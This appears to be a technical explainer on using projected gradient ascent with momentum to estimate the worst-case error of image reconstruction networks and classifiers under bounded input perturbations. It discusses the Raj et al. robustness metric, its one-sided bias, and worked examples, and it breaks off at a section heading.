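# Projected gradient ascent with momentum as a robustness metric: estimating a network's worst-case error and what the estimate can show

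## Worst-case error in an epsilon ball and the search for it

Projected gradient ascent (PGA) with momentum is a numerical search for the small change to a neural network's input that raises the network's error the most. To measure a trained network's robustness, researchers run the search on each sample in a test set and average the errors it reaches. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, stated the measure in this form for networks that reconstruct images, such as medical scans, from indirect measurements. Work on image classifiers had already used nearly the same search under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). The names differ only because maximizing the error is equivalent to minimizing its negative.

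Ordinary test error is almost useless for predicting what such a search will find. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* trains a small network to read handwritten digits, and it mislabels about 1.1% of the test images. After a 20-step search that can change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same network mislabels about 71%.

The search can miss the worst-case error because it follows the slope of the error uphill from its starting point, and a higher peak may lie elsewhere. The errors it finds are real errors of the network, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the largest of them. The size of the gap between the two is usually unknown, and most arguments about the measure are about that gap.

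### Perturbations, balls and the worst case

A trained network is a function f with fixed weights that maps an input y to an output f(y). An error function L compares that output with the right answer x. A test sample is a pair (y, x) not used in training. In a reconstruction network, y is the measurements, x is the true image, and L is the squared distance ‖f(y) − x‖², the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. In a classifier, y is an image, x is its label, and L is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right label.

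A perturbation δ is a change added to the input, so that the network receives y + δ. Its size is measured with a norm, usually ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared components. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any component. The epsilon ball is the set of all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. When δ has two components, the ℓ2 ball is a disc of radius ε and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε.

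A value of ε can't be interpreted without knowing the norm, because in high dimensions the corners of an ℓ∞ ball lie much farther from the centre than any point of an ℓ2 ball with the same radius. An ℓ2 bound limits the combined change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the rest, whereas an ℓ∞ bound lets every pixel change by ε at once. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball are therefore at an ℓ2 distance of ε√n from the centre, where n is the number of components. For a digit image with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 extends to an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.

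The worst-case error on one sample is then

max L(f(y + δ), x) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

When ε = 0, the worst-case error equals the ordinary error. It never decreases as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one.

In reconstruction, the perturbation can go in one of two places. The measurements are y = Ax, where x is the image and the matrix A describes the measuring device. One can add δ to y, in measurement space, or add r to x, in image space, which changes the measurements by Ar. Raj and colleagues perturb the measurements. For classifiers, the perturbed image often has to meet an extra condition. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) requires every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so that the image remains valid.

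Averaging the worst-case error over the data distribution gives the robust risk. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, write it for squared reconstruction error as

R(f) = E[ max ‖f(y + δ) − x‖² ], with the maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The maximum is inside the average, so each sample gets the perturbation that maximizes its own error. A single δ shared by all samples would give a smaller value. In practice, the average is over a test set because the full distribution is unavailable. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) sought to minimize the same quantity during training, using a classifier's loss as the error.

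Classifier studies more often report robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the percentage of images that the network labels correctly both without a perturbation and under every perturbation in the ball. Whether the network labels an image correctly is a yes-or-no outcome, which gives the search no gradient to follow, so the search maximizes the cross-entropy as a proxy.

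The loss is an imperfect stand-in for misclassification. Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives the right one a probability of 0.30 at some point in the ball and each of the others about 0.08. The classifier is correct there, with a loss of 1.20. At another point, the right label has 0.45 and one wrong label has 0.50, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is 0.80. A search that returned only the point of highest loss would miss this error. A search used to measure robust accuracy should therefore check the predicted label at every step.

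### Why the maximum needs a search

One can compute the maximum exactly for a few simple networks, including linear ones. There is no formula for a deep network, because the error is not a concave function of δ. A concave function is shaped like a single dome, so if no small move from a point leads higher, that point is a maximum, and steady climbing reaches it. When a function is not concave, a point can be the highest in its neighbourhood and still be far below the maximum.

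A network with one input is enough to show the trouble. Suppose its output exceeds the right answer by

0.1 + δ + 6 · max(0, −δ − 0.05),

and let ε be 0.1. The last term is one rectified linear unit (ReLU), the bent-line function that many deep networks contain in great numbers. At δ = 0 the squared error is 0.01, and it slopes upward to the right, reaching 0.04 at the edge of the ball, δ = 0.1. To the left it first falls, to 0.0025 at δ = −0.05. There the ReLU switches on and the error climbs steeply to 0.09 at the other edge. The worst-case error is 0.09. A search that starts at zero and goes uphill finds 0.04, and nothing it meets on the way suggests that it went in the wrong direction.

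The found error is the largest error the search reached inside the ball, 0.04 in the example. The optimisation error is the worst-case error minus the found error, 0.05 in the example. Normally only the found error is known.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the quality of PGD's solution in advance, but argue from experiments that the problem is more tractable than it looks. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) calls the global maximum impossible to find in practice, even for small inputs and outputs. This is a fair description for a network that reconstructs a full-size scan, and the paper's method accordingly searches for local maxima. As a general claim it is too strong, because exact solvers exist for small classifiers.

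Backpropagation makes the climb practical. During training, it computes the slope of the error with respect to each weight. Carrying the same calculation back one stage further gives the slope with respect to each component of the input. The search keeps the weights fixed and changes only δ. One forward pass and one backward pass give the whole gradient, however many pixels there are, so a search of k steps takes about k forward and k backward passes. A ReLU has no slope at its corner, but the inputs that land on a corner take up no volume in the ball, and software picks a value there.

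### The search, line by line

Besides the network, the algorithm stores the current perturbation δ, a velocity v that is a running sum of past gradients, and the best perturbation so far. Π denotes projection back onto the ball.

```
δ ← starting perturbation;  v ← 0;  best ← δ
repeat for the chosen number of steps:
    g ← gradient of L(f(y + δ), x) with respect to δ
    v ← μv + g
    δ ← Π(δ + ηv)
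    if L(f(y + δ), x) exceeds the error at best:  best ← δ
return best and its error
```

μ, from 0 up to 1, sets the fraction of the old velocity kept at each step, and η is the step size. With μ = 0, the velocity is the latest gradient and the algorithm is plain PGA. A run is one pass through the listing, and a restart is a second run from a different starting perturbation.

The line that keeps the best perturbation adds little computation, because the next step needs the forward pass anyway. The line is needed because the error does not rise at every step. A step can overshoot a peak, and momentum makes overshooting more likely. Some code omits the line, such as the function in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, which returns the perturbation from the last step.

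*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* also uses gradient ascent with momentum, but it subtracts a penalty proportional to ‖r‖² from the error instead of projecting the perturbation r onto a ball. The penalty discourages large perturbations but does not forbid them, so the search determines the size of the final perturbation. With a ball, the experimenter fixes ε beforehand and can compare two networks at the same ε.

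### Where to start and which gradient to use

The simplest start is δ = 0, the unperturbed input, which makes the result repeatable. Krainovic and colleagues start there, and so does the basic form of PGD in Doldo and colleagues. The alternative is to start at a random point in the norm ball. CleverHans, a software library of attacks on classifiers, has an option to draw that point uniformly.

The one-input example shows one advantage of random starts. A quarter of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 lies to the left of the dip, so with small steps a uniformly random start leads to the true worst case one time in four, while a start at zero never does, however often it is repeated.

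The other is specific to squared error. The gradient of ‖f(y + δ) − x‖² is twice the network's transposed Jacobian times the current reconstruction error. If the network reconstructs the unperturbed sample perfectly, this gradient is zero at δ = 0 and the search never moves, even if a tiny perturbation would ruin the image. Real reconstructions are never perfect, so the search does start, but the first raw gradients can be tiny when the network is very accurate.

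Researchers often rescale the gradient because raw gradient steps are proportional to the local slope, so a step size that suits one sample may make slow progress on another. Dividing the gradient by its ℓ2 norm keeps its direction and fixes its length, so η alone sets the step length in plain PGA. Krainovic and colleagues do this in their ℓ2 ball.

For an ℓ∞ ball, the usual step direction is the sign of each gradient component, +1 or −1, so a gradient of (3, −0.01) becomes (1, −1). If no component may move by more than η, and the error is close to linear over that distance, the error increases most when every component moves by the full η in its own uphill direction. Moving the second component adds little, but it doesn't limit how far the first can move. In an ℓ2 ball it does, and the best direction under the same linear approximation is the normalised gradient. *Mind the Box* (2021) puts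 all the variants into one formula, a step along a chosen function of the gradient followed by a projection onto the allowed set.

Momentum adds a choice of whether to rescale the gradients before or after adding them to the running sum, called the velocity. The method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) does both. As described in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), it divides each new gradient by its ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its components), adds the result to the velocity, and takes a step along the sign of the velocity. Dividing by the norm stops a single steep gradient from dominating the sum, and taking the sign keeps every step the same size.

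### Step size, number of steps and momentum

If the total path is too short, the search tests a smaller ball than the one reported. Twenty steps of 0.001 from δ = 0 reach a distance of at most 0.02, even if ε is larger. Krainovic and colleagues avoid this by setting the step size η to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, a rule they credit to Mądry and colleagues. The total path is then 2.5ε. Since the ball's diameter is 2ε, the search can cross from any starting point to any other and still have at least ε/2 left for moving along the boundary. With ε = 0.1 and 100 steps, η is 0.0025. A straight climb from zero then reaches the boundary at step 40, leaving 60 steps.

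The rule is a convention, and well-known experiments depart from it. For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. Those steps can move each component of the perturbation by at most 0.4. This is more than the radius but less than the 0.6 between opposite faces of the ball, so a component that starts near one face cannot reach the opposite face.

Continuing the same run for more steps never lowers the error found if one keeps the best perturbation. Whether it raises the error depends on the sample. On one of their networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50.0% under 7 steps and 45.8% under 20. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended network for the much larger ImageNet collection and needed a median of only three steps to change the label, while some images on other networks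 took thousands. They counted the steps to a wrong label, which is easier to find than the maximum error. Liang and colleagues recorded when a self-tuning version of PGD found its highest value on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 from a subset of ImageNet, and the step varied widely from image to image. The default limit in the widely used AutoAttack package often ended the search too early, and even their own limits of 500 and 1,000 steps could be too low. Using the same number of steps for the whole test set, as nearly everyone does, therefore leaves a different optimisation error on each sample.

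With momentum, the same η can produce much longer steps. If the gradient stays at g for many steps, the velocity approaches g/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.9 this is 10g, so the steps become ten times as long. The 2.5ε rule in Krainovic and colleagues is for a search without momentum. Adding μ = 0.9 without changing η makes the search much coarser, unless each step uses only the sign or direction of the velocity.

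*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* says that the running sum steadies the update direction and helps the search escape poor local maxima, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) repeats the first reason. The escape is limited because velocity can carry the search across a dip only if the dip lies ahead. In the one-input example, the dip is behind the search. Every gradient from δ = 0 onward points right, so the velocity does too, and momentum only brings the search to the wrong edge sooner. There is no standard value of μ for reconstruction networks, and Raj and colleagues say only that they selected the parameters empirically.

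### Projection and a velocity that points outwards

Projection replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it and leaves all other points unchanged. Suppose the ball is centered at the origin with radius 0.1, and a step lands on (0.12, 0.16). In the ℓ2 norm this point has length 0.2, twice the radius, so the projection halves it to (0.06, 0.08), which keeps its direction. In the ℓ∞ norm each component has its own limit of 0.1, so the projection gives (0.1, 0.1). This changes the direction because the larger component is cut by more.

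A pixel range adds a second constraint. For an ℓ2 ball, Liang and colleagues describe projecting twice, first clipping the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and then shrinking the perturbation into the ball. The result satisfies both constraints because shrinking moves the image back towards the original, whose pixels were already in range. However, it may not be the closest such point to the image before projection.

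In the listing above, the projection changes δ but not the velocity v. Once the search reaches the boundary, it often spends much of its time there. If v points straight out of an ℓ2 ball, each step leaves the ball and the projection puts δ back exactly where it was. This may mean that the search has found a local maximum. At a local maximum on the boundary, the gradient points straight outwards, since any sideways component would mean that moving along the boundary could still raise the error.

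The velocity accumulates past gradients, so it can keep pointing outwards after the gradient has turned inwards. For example, a long series of gradients of +1 can hold a component at its upper limit in an ℓ∞ ball. With μ = 0.9, the component's velocity is then near 10. If the gradient changes to −1, the velocity falls to 8, then 6.2, then 4.58, and turns negative only at the seventh step. The component therefore stays at the limit for six steps even though the gradient points inwards. With μ = 0.5, it would leave at the second step.

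In an ℓ2 ball, an outward velocity also slows sideways movement. Suppose δ is (0.1, 0), on the boundary, and a step adds 0.05 sideways. Projection gives about (0.089, 0.045). If the step also adds 0.1 outwards, it reaches (0.2, 0.05), which projects to about (0.097, 0.024), so the sideways gain is roughly half as large.

The result is still valid, because the algorithm keeps the best perturbation it has seen, but some steps are wasted. An implementation can waste fewer steps by clearing the outward part of the velocity after each projection, or by building the momentum from the moves that δ actually made. CleverHans has a similar option for the pixel range, which ignores a pixel's gradient component when the pixel is already at its limit and the next step would be clipped.

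### What a found error proves

Call the perturbation that the search returns δ*. Projection guarantees that δ* lies in the ball. The worst-case error is the maximum over the entire ball, δ* included. Therefore

L(f(y + δ*), x) ≤ max L(f(y + δ), x) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

that is, found error ≤ worst-case error. The argument uses nothing about gradients, momentum or step size. A search with absurd settings satisfies the inequality as surely as a good one does. What it does need is that the reported error belongs to a point inside the ball, so a program that evaluated the error before the projection could break it.

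Because the inequality holds for each sample, the mean error found by the search over a test set is at most the mean worst-case error, and the difference is the mean optimisation error. The estimate can therefore understate the robust risk on the test set and make a network look more robust than it is. Generalising from the test set to the distribution adds sampling error, which can go in either direction. More test samples reduce the sampling error but not the optimisation error.

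The search can underestimate worst-case error, but it can overestimate robust accuracy. If it finds a perturbation that changes a correct label, the image is not robust. If it finds none, the image may be robust, or the search may have missed a perturbation that works. Accuracy under attack therefore counts every robust image and possibly some that are not robust, so it is at least the robust accuracy. Doldo and colleagues call it an upper bound that stronger attacks tighten.

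*From adversarial examples to training robust models* gives a small example of the bound tightening. Its second digit network, trained on perturbed images, mislabelled 2.58% of the test images under a single large step, 2.83% under 20 steps of PGD and 2.86% under 40. Each figure is a lower bound on the network's true error rate in that ball, so the true rate is at least 2.86%. The closeness of the last two figures is encouraging, but it does not prove that the bound is near the true rate, because several searches of the same kind can all miss the same peak.

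The estimate's one-sidedness matters most when it is used to rank networks. Suppose network A is the one-input example, with a found error of 0.04 and a worst-case error of 0.09, and network B has a worst-case error of 0.05, which the search finds exactly. The estimate ranks A as more robust, although B is. Both found errors are correct lower bounds, but lower bounds alone are not enough to determine which network has the larger worst-case error. That requires an upper bound on A's or B's error, such as a certificate (a proof that the error stays below a stated value throughout the ball), or a reason to believe that the search comes about equally close to the maximum on both.

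## A robustness metric for image reconstruction networks

Raj and colleagues proposed a new way to train reconstruction networks and needed a robustness metric to show that it worked. Their main test problem is compressed sensing, in which a device takes far fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Many images fit the same measurements, and the network has to output a plausible one. A tiny change in the measurements could make it output a very different image.

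### The definition

For an image x and a radius ε, they define

Δmax(x, ε) = max ‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

This is the worst-case error on one sample, with an ℓ2 ball in measurement space. The metric ρ(ε) is the mean of Δmax over all images that the network might meet, and the estimate of it is the average over N test images:

ρ̂(ε) = (1/N) · [Δmax(x₁, ε) + … + Δmax(x_N, ε)].

The smaller ρ̂ is, the more robust the network. Each ε gives one value, so a network gets a curve.

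ρ is almost the robust risk of Krainovic and colleagues, except for the centre of the ball. They search around measurements that already contain random noise, whereas Raj and colleagues search around the exact measurements Ax, so δ has to stand for the noise as well.

The error is a sum of squared errors over pixels, so ρ̂ depends on the size of the image. An error of 0.1 in every pixel adds up to 7.84 for a digit with 784 pixels and about 123 for a colour photograph with 12,288 values. ρ̂ can rank networks that reconstruct the same images from the same measurements at the same ε, but it isn't much use for comparing networks across problems.

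### Why they perturb the measurements

The attack in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* changes the image before A is applied. Raj and colleagues argue that this can miss the worst perturbations, and they give a two-pixel example. Let A = diag(1, r) and f = diag(1, 1/r), with r small. The device A leaves the first pixel unchanged and shrinks the second by the factor r, and f undoes this exactly.

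Let r and ε both be 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the second pixel changes the second measurement by only 0.01. The reconstruction f scales that change back up, so the output moves by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. Adding 0.1 directly to the second measurement moves the output by 1, a squared error of 1. As r shrinks further, the first error stays at 0.01 while the second grows without limit.

In the image-space case, f correctly reconstructs an altered image, so the measured error is the alteration itself. An image-space search on this f therefore cannot return more than ε², however small r is.

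The two sets of perturbations are easier to compare when drawn in measurement space. A maps the disc of image changes to an ellipse that reaches 0.1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The disc of measurement changes reaches 0.1 along both axes, and the damaging perturbations are in the part of this disc outside the ellipse.

The example depends on the scale of A, because the ellipse's half-widths are ε times the singular values of A, the factors by which A stretches or shrinks its principal directions. If A were diag(100, 10), the ellipse would contain the whole disc, and the image-space search would be the harsher test. The same is true of the random Gaussian matrices in the paper's own experiments. For the digits, random matrix theory puts their singular values between about 1.8 and 3.8, so an image-space ball, once mapped through A, more than covers the measurement-space ball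 of the same radius. The part of the argument that holds at any scale is that an image-space search perturbs the measurements least along the directions with the smallest singular values, which an accurate reconstruction has to amplify most.

A second reason is that noise can produce perturbations that no change of image could. If a device takes the same reading twice, noise can make the two readings disagree, but a change of image can't, so an image-space search will never try such a disagreement. This matters for a network that takes y directly, but not for the paper's own compressed sensing networks, which receive Aᵀy instead. In this example, multiplying by Aᵀ adds the two readings together, so a disagreement of +0.1 and −0.1 cancels before it reaches the network. For any A, Aᵀ removes exactly the part of δ that is perpendicular to everything A can produce.

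The third reason is that the matrix itself may be wrong. If the real device is A + Ã, its measurements are off by Ãx, and a ball in measurement space can include that error as one more δ. van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) make a similar choice for similar reasons in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*. They hold the distribution of images fixed and look for the worst distribution of measurements given each image, which covers both noise and an imperfect model of the device. They argue that perturbing images and measurements together ignores the physics and can be too pessimistic. They limit the average perturbation, so the adversary may perturb the measurements of some images more than others. If perturbations are measured by squared length and their average may be at most ε², the worst case is therefore at least as bad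 as ρ(ε).

### One search per test image

Raj and colleagues estimate Δmax by PGA with momentum, which they note has to run "only once for every sample" in the test set. A finished network's weights are fixed, so one search per test image supplies every term in the average. Training on worst-case perturbations would take more computation because it would need a new search for every image in every epoch (one pass through the training images). The weights keep changing during training, so a perturbation that was the worst in one epoch may be harmless in the next.

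Suppose, for illustration, that a search takes 100 steps with one gradient each. Training on 160,000 images for 100 epochs, if each image is searched in every epoch, needs 160,000 × 100 × 100 = 1.6 billion gradients. Testing on 40,000 images needs 4 million, which is 400 times fewer. A full set of curves needs more, because the searches must be repeated for every network and every ε, but four networks at six values of ε still need only 96 million.

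None of this shows that one run finds the maximum, or even gives a strong reason to stop at one run. Ten starts per test image would take 40 million gradients, a fortieth of the computation used for training, and on image classifiers extra starts do find errors that the first run missed. Raj and colleagues write of needing to "solve" the maximisation once per sample, but in practice one can only search for the maximum.

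### A second network for training

Running PGA throughout training would have taken too much computation, so Raj and colleagues trained a second network, the generator G, to produce the perturbations. G maps the measurements to a perturbation δ in a single pass. They trained the two networks in alternation, G to increase the reconstruction error and f to reduce a weighted sum of its errors on clean and perturbed measurements. In the first epochs they trained f only on clean measurements, because training diverged if they added perturbations while f's output was still nearly random. After that, they split each batch of 128 images into four sets and updated G on each set just before using it to perturb that set's measurements, so that G was tuned to those images.

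The size limit on G's output is enforced only approximately, through a penalty on large outputs. In both versions of the paper, the printed formula compares the squared length of the output with ε, where one would expect ε². For digits, ε = 2 in training, so the penalty as printed starts at a length of about 1.4. This does not affect the validity of ρ̂, because the testing uses PGA with a strict ball and does not involve G.

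Testing with PGA was the right decision because a network trained against G may resist G's perturbations in particular, and a test with G would then overstate its robustness. Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, also observe that network-generated attacks mainly save time during training and often do less damage than an iterative search.

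Raj (2020) soon tried an alternative to G in a master's thesis, *Generative models and robustness in deep learning for inverse problems*, training reconstruction networks to minimise an upper bound on the error. The bound comes from interval bound propagation, which calculates the range each value inside the network can take when the input varies within given limits. Raj reports that this took less computation than training with G and gave slightly better robustness.

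### The experiments

The comparison covers four ways of training the same kind of reconstruction network. The first is ordinary training, and the second adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The third produces a Parseval network, in which a penalty pushes every layer towards a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A layer with such a constant never enlarges the difference between two inputs. The fourth is adversarial training with G.

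The images came from two datasets, MNIST and CelebA. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and the network had to reconstruct each from 100 measurements, roughly one for every eight pixel values. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, here cropped to 64 × 64 pixels with three colour channels, and the network had to reconstruct each from 1,000 measurements, roughly one for every twelve pixel values.

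Each collection also had two measurement matrices, one with independent random entries from a Gaussian distribution and one made of randomly chosen rows and columns of a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes a signal as a sum of cosine waves. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, was close to 2 for the Gaussian matrices, so they scale all directions in measurement space fairly evenly. For the DCT matrices it was 8.9 with MNIST and 7.9 with CelebA, not far from the 10 of the two-pixel example.

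With the Gaussian matrices, the adversarially trained networks had the lowest ρ̂ across the range of ε, including ε = 0, by a roughly constant margin. With the DCT matrices, all four networks had about the same ρ̂ at ε = 0, but as ε increased, the adversarially trained one had the lowest ρ̂ by a growing margin.

Raj and colleagues count both results as gains in robustness, but the Gaussian one is weaker evidence than it looks. A lead at ε = 0 is a lead in ordinary accuracy, and if it doesn't grow with ε, the perturbations add about as much error to one network as to the other. Suppose ρ̂ rises from 10 to 14 for one network and from 7 to 11 for another. The second is better at both points, but the perturbations add 4 to each network's error. Raj and colleagues themselves remark that adversarial training acted here as an excellent regulariser, meaning that it improved reconstruction from clean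 measurements.

The DCT curves are better evidence of a difference in sensitivity. Krainovic and colleagues note that in most imaging problems the effect of an ℓ2 perturbation on the squared error is roughly proportional to ε². The errors of networks that differ in sensitivity should therefore move further apart as ε grows, as they did with the DCT matrices.

The paper attributes the contrast to conditioning. When A is well-conditioned, the reconstruction doesn't have to amplify any direction much more than the others, so adversarial training has less to correct. That is plausible, but scale may also have contributed. A digit whose pixels are nearly all close to −1 or 1 has a length of about 28, and the Gaussian matrix preserves length on average, so ε = 2 is about 7% of the measurements' length. The paper doesn't give the DCT matrix's scaling, but with the usual orthonormal scaling, the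 measurements would have a typical length of 10 or less, and the same ε would be at least 20% of that length.

In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020, Raj and colleagues added an attack on FBPConvNet, a network for low-dose X-ray computed tomography (CT). FBPConvNet first makes a rough image by filtered back-projection, a standard formula for turning X-ray projections into a picture, and then cleans up that image. The measurements were projections from 143 angles, and the reference images were made from 1,000. Because the perturbation is in the projections, the search has to carry the gradient back through the network and then through the filtered back-projection. On the 221 test images, the attack produced streaks and other artefacts in the output of the normally trained network, and adversarial training mostly prevented them. The evidence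 is a set of example images, with no ρ̂ curve for CT.

### The missing search settings

Neither the preprint nor the main text of the ICML paper gives enough detail to repeat the search. Both omit the number of steps, the step size, the momentum and the starting perturbation. Neither mentions restarts, so the search presumably runs once per image. It is also unclear whether the search rescales its gradients and whether it returns the best perturbation or the last. The ICML paper does give a momentum of 0.9, but for training a small linear network.

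Raj and colleagues selected the parameters empirically, which is reasonable if it means trying several settings and keeping the ones that find the largest errors. The ranking depends on whether they did this for each network separately. If they tuned the search on the normally trained network and used raw gradients, a network with gentler slopes would get shorter steps, and its perturbations might stop well short of the edge of the ball. Adversarial training probably makes the slopes gentler, so the search may have underestimated the worst-case error most for the network that came out best.

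That is possible, but nothing in the paper shows that it happened. Ruling it out would have taken little work. One could double the number of steps and check whether ρ̂ changes, or report how many perturbations ended on the boundary for each network.

### Sampling error and optimisation error

The paper uses the symbol ρ̂ both for the average of the true maxima and for the number that PGA returns. Keeping them apart makes it clear which errors a larger test set can cure. Write Fᵢ for the found error on test image i. Then

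ρ(ε) − mean of Fᵢ = [ρ(ε) − mean of Δmax(xᵢ, ε)] + mean of [Δmax(xᵢ, ε) − Fᵢ].

The first bracket is the sampling error, which has a typical size of s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of Δmax across images. The other term is the mean optimisation error. Adding images makes the measurement of this shortfall more precise but does not reduce it.

Suppose the true ρ(ε) is 50, the search reaches 40 on average, and the found errors have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 test images, the 95% confidence interval is about 36 to 44. With 10,000 images, it narrows to about 39.6 to 40.4, but the estimate is still about 10 too low. Error bars on ρ̂ cover only sampling error, so a reader who treats them as the whole uncertainty will be overconfident.

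When several networks are compared on the same test images, much of the sampling error cancels, since a hard image tends to be hard for all of them. The optimisation error cancels only if the search underestimates the worst-case error equally for every network.

Theory can bound the first kind of error without bounding the second. *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) studies networks for compressed sensing whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. It proves bounds on their generalisation error under attack, which is the gap between the average error on the training data and the expected error on new data. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, here with an ℓ2 limit. Bounds for this one-step attack don't rule out that a longer search would find much larger errors on the same networks.

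### What later researchers kept and changed

Later work has mostly kept maximising an error over a ball, but changed the details. Krainovic and colleagues stay closest to the original method, and they report how they ran their search. They estimated the robust risk of U-nets, a common type of image-to-image network, to test whether adding Gaussian noise during training could replace adversarial training. For removing noise from images, the two kinds of training produced about equally robust networks. For deblurring and compressed sensing, adding noise improved robustness, but could improve it less than adversarial training did.

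A more consequential change is to measure the error against the network's own clean output f(y) instead of the true image. *Memory-efficient model-based deep learning with convergence and robustness guarantees* (Pramanik, Zimmerman and Jacob, 2022) does this for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), using projected gradient ascent over an ℓ2 ball in measurement space. The ball's radius is a fixed fraction of the length of the measurement vector, which removes the problem of scale described above. Saberi and colleagues also compare with the clean output, because an attacker wouldn't have the true image. They report that attacks using the true image led to the same conclusions.

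Comparing the perturbed output with the clean output separates sensitivity from ordinary inaccuracy, whereas ρ̂ combines the two. But a useless network that returned the same grey square for every input would score a perfect zero, while its ρ̂ would be large. With ρ̂, the gradient at δ = 0 vanishes for a perfect reconstruction, but with the clean output as the reference it vanishes for every network, so the search needs a random start or some other way to move away from δ = 0.

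MRI researchers also differ on whether to bound the perturbation in the image domain or in k-space. An MRI scanner records its data in k-space, where each value gives the strength of one spatial frequency. According to Saberi and colleagues, most attacks use an ℓ∞ ball in the image domain, which limits the change to each pixel, while attacks in k-space use an ℓ2 ball, for which they cite Raj and colleagues. The ℓ2 ball is used in k-space because low frequencies are far stronger than high ones, so a single limit on every value would be trivial for the low frequencies and enormous for the high ones.

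Saberi and colleagues perturb the zero-filled image rather than x or y. This is the rough picture that comes from applying the transposed device matrix to the measurements, and the network receives it as input. With several receiver coils, the scanner records more numbers than the image has pixels, and Saberi and colleagues give a formula that turns any change in the zero-filled image into a matching change at the recorded points in k-space. A perturbation found by searching in this image therefore corresponds to something the scanner could have recorded, although a ball in one space is not a ball in the other.

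Saberi and colleagues also ran an attack directly in k-space, imitating the isolated spikes that electrical faults in a scanner can add to the data. They placed 25 spikes at random, mostly at low frequencies, limited each to 6% of the largest measured value, and used ten PGD steps to choose their strengths. The zero-filled image looked unchanged, but the reconstruction showed clear artefacts. This is good support for testing in measurement space, since these faults occur there.

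Their results are in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher is better. On 75 knee images, the attack reduced an undefended network to 16.16 decibels, and their defence raised this to 34.69, which corresponds to a mean squared error about 70 times smaller. Averaging decibels over images gives rare large errors less weight than ρ̂ does, because ρ̂ averages squared errors. If two images have squared errors of 1 and 100, the ordinary mean is 50.5, but the average in decibels corresponds to a squared error of 10.

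The largest squared error may also not be the most dangerous one. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes a search, which needs no reference image, for perturbations that insert a chosen false detail into the reconstruction. In an otherwise correct reconstruction of 320 × 320 pixels, a false spot that changes 20 pixels by 0.5 adds 5 to the squared error, while a faint haze that changes every pixel by 0.05 adds 256. A search for Δmax would choose the haze, though the spot would probably mislead a radiologist more.

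## Linear reconstruction, where the exact worst case is known

For a linear reconstruction, one can compute the exact worst-case error and compare the search with it. Here f multiplies the measurements by a fixed matrix B, as filtered back-projection does. The clean residual u = BAx − x is the error that B makes without a perturbation. Adding δ to the measurements changes the output by Bδ, so the squared error becomes

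‖Bδ + u‖².

If the measurements also contain noise z, then u includes Bz. The error is a convex function of δ, so its maximum over an ℓ2 ball lies on the boundary. Gradient ascent can still end at a boundary point that isn't the maximum, so this case tests whether the search finds the worst case, which is known exactly.

### A perfect clean reconstruction

When u = 0, the worst-case error is ε²σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value of B, and the worst perturbation points along the direction that B stretches most.

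The gradient is 2BᵀBδ, so one step of PGA without momentum multiplies the part of δ along the i-th singular direction by 1 + 2ησᵢ². Projection then shrinks all the parts by the same factor. This is power iteration, the standard method for finding the direction a matrix stretches most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it.

The two-pixel reconstruction from the previous section, with r = 0.1, is B = diag(1, 10). With ε = 0.1, the worst-case error is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The ascent starts at (0.09, 0.01), which points almost entirely in the wrong direction, and uses η = 0.005. Each step multiplies the first component by 1.01 and the second by 2.

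| Step | δ after projection | Found error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.090, 0.010) | 0.02 |
| 1 | (0.091, 0.020) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (0.092, 0.040) | 0.17 |
| 3 | (0.076, 0.065) | 0.43 |
| 4 | (0.051, 0.086) | 0.75 |
| 5 | (0.028, 0.096) | 0.92 |
| 6 | (0.015, 0.099) | 0.98 |

From there the optimisation error falls almost fourfold with each step. A three-step search would have reported less than half of the true value.

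If the clean reconstruction is perfect, a search that starts at δ = 0 never moves, so here it would return an error of 0 instead of 1. A random start avoids this because, with probability 1, it has a nonzero component along the second axis.

### Why momentum helps when the top singular values are close

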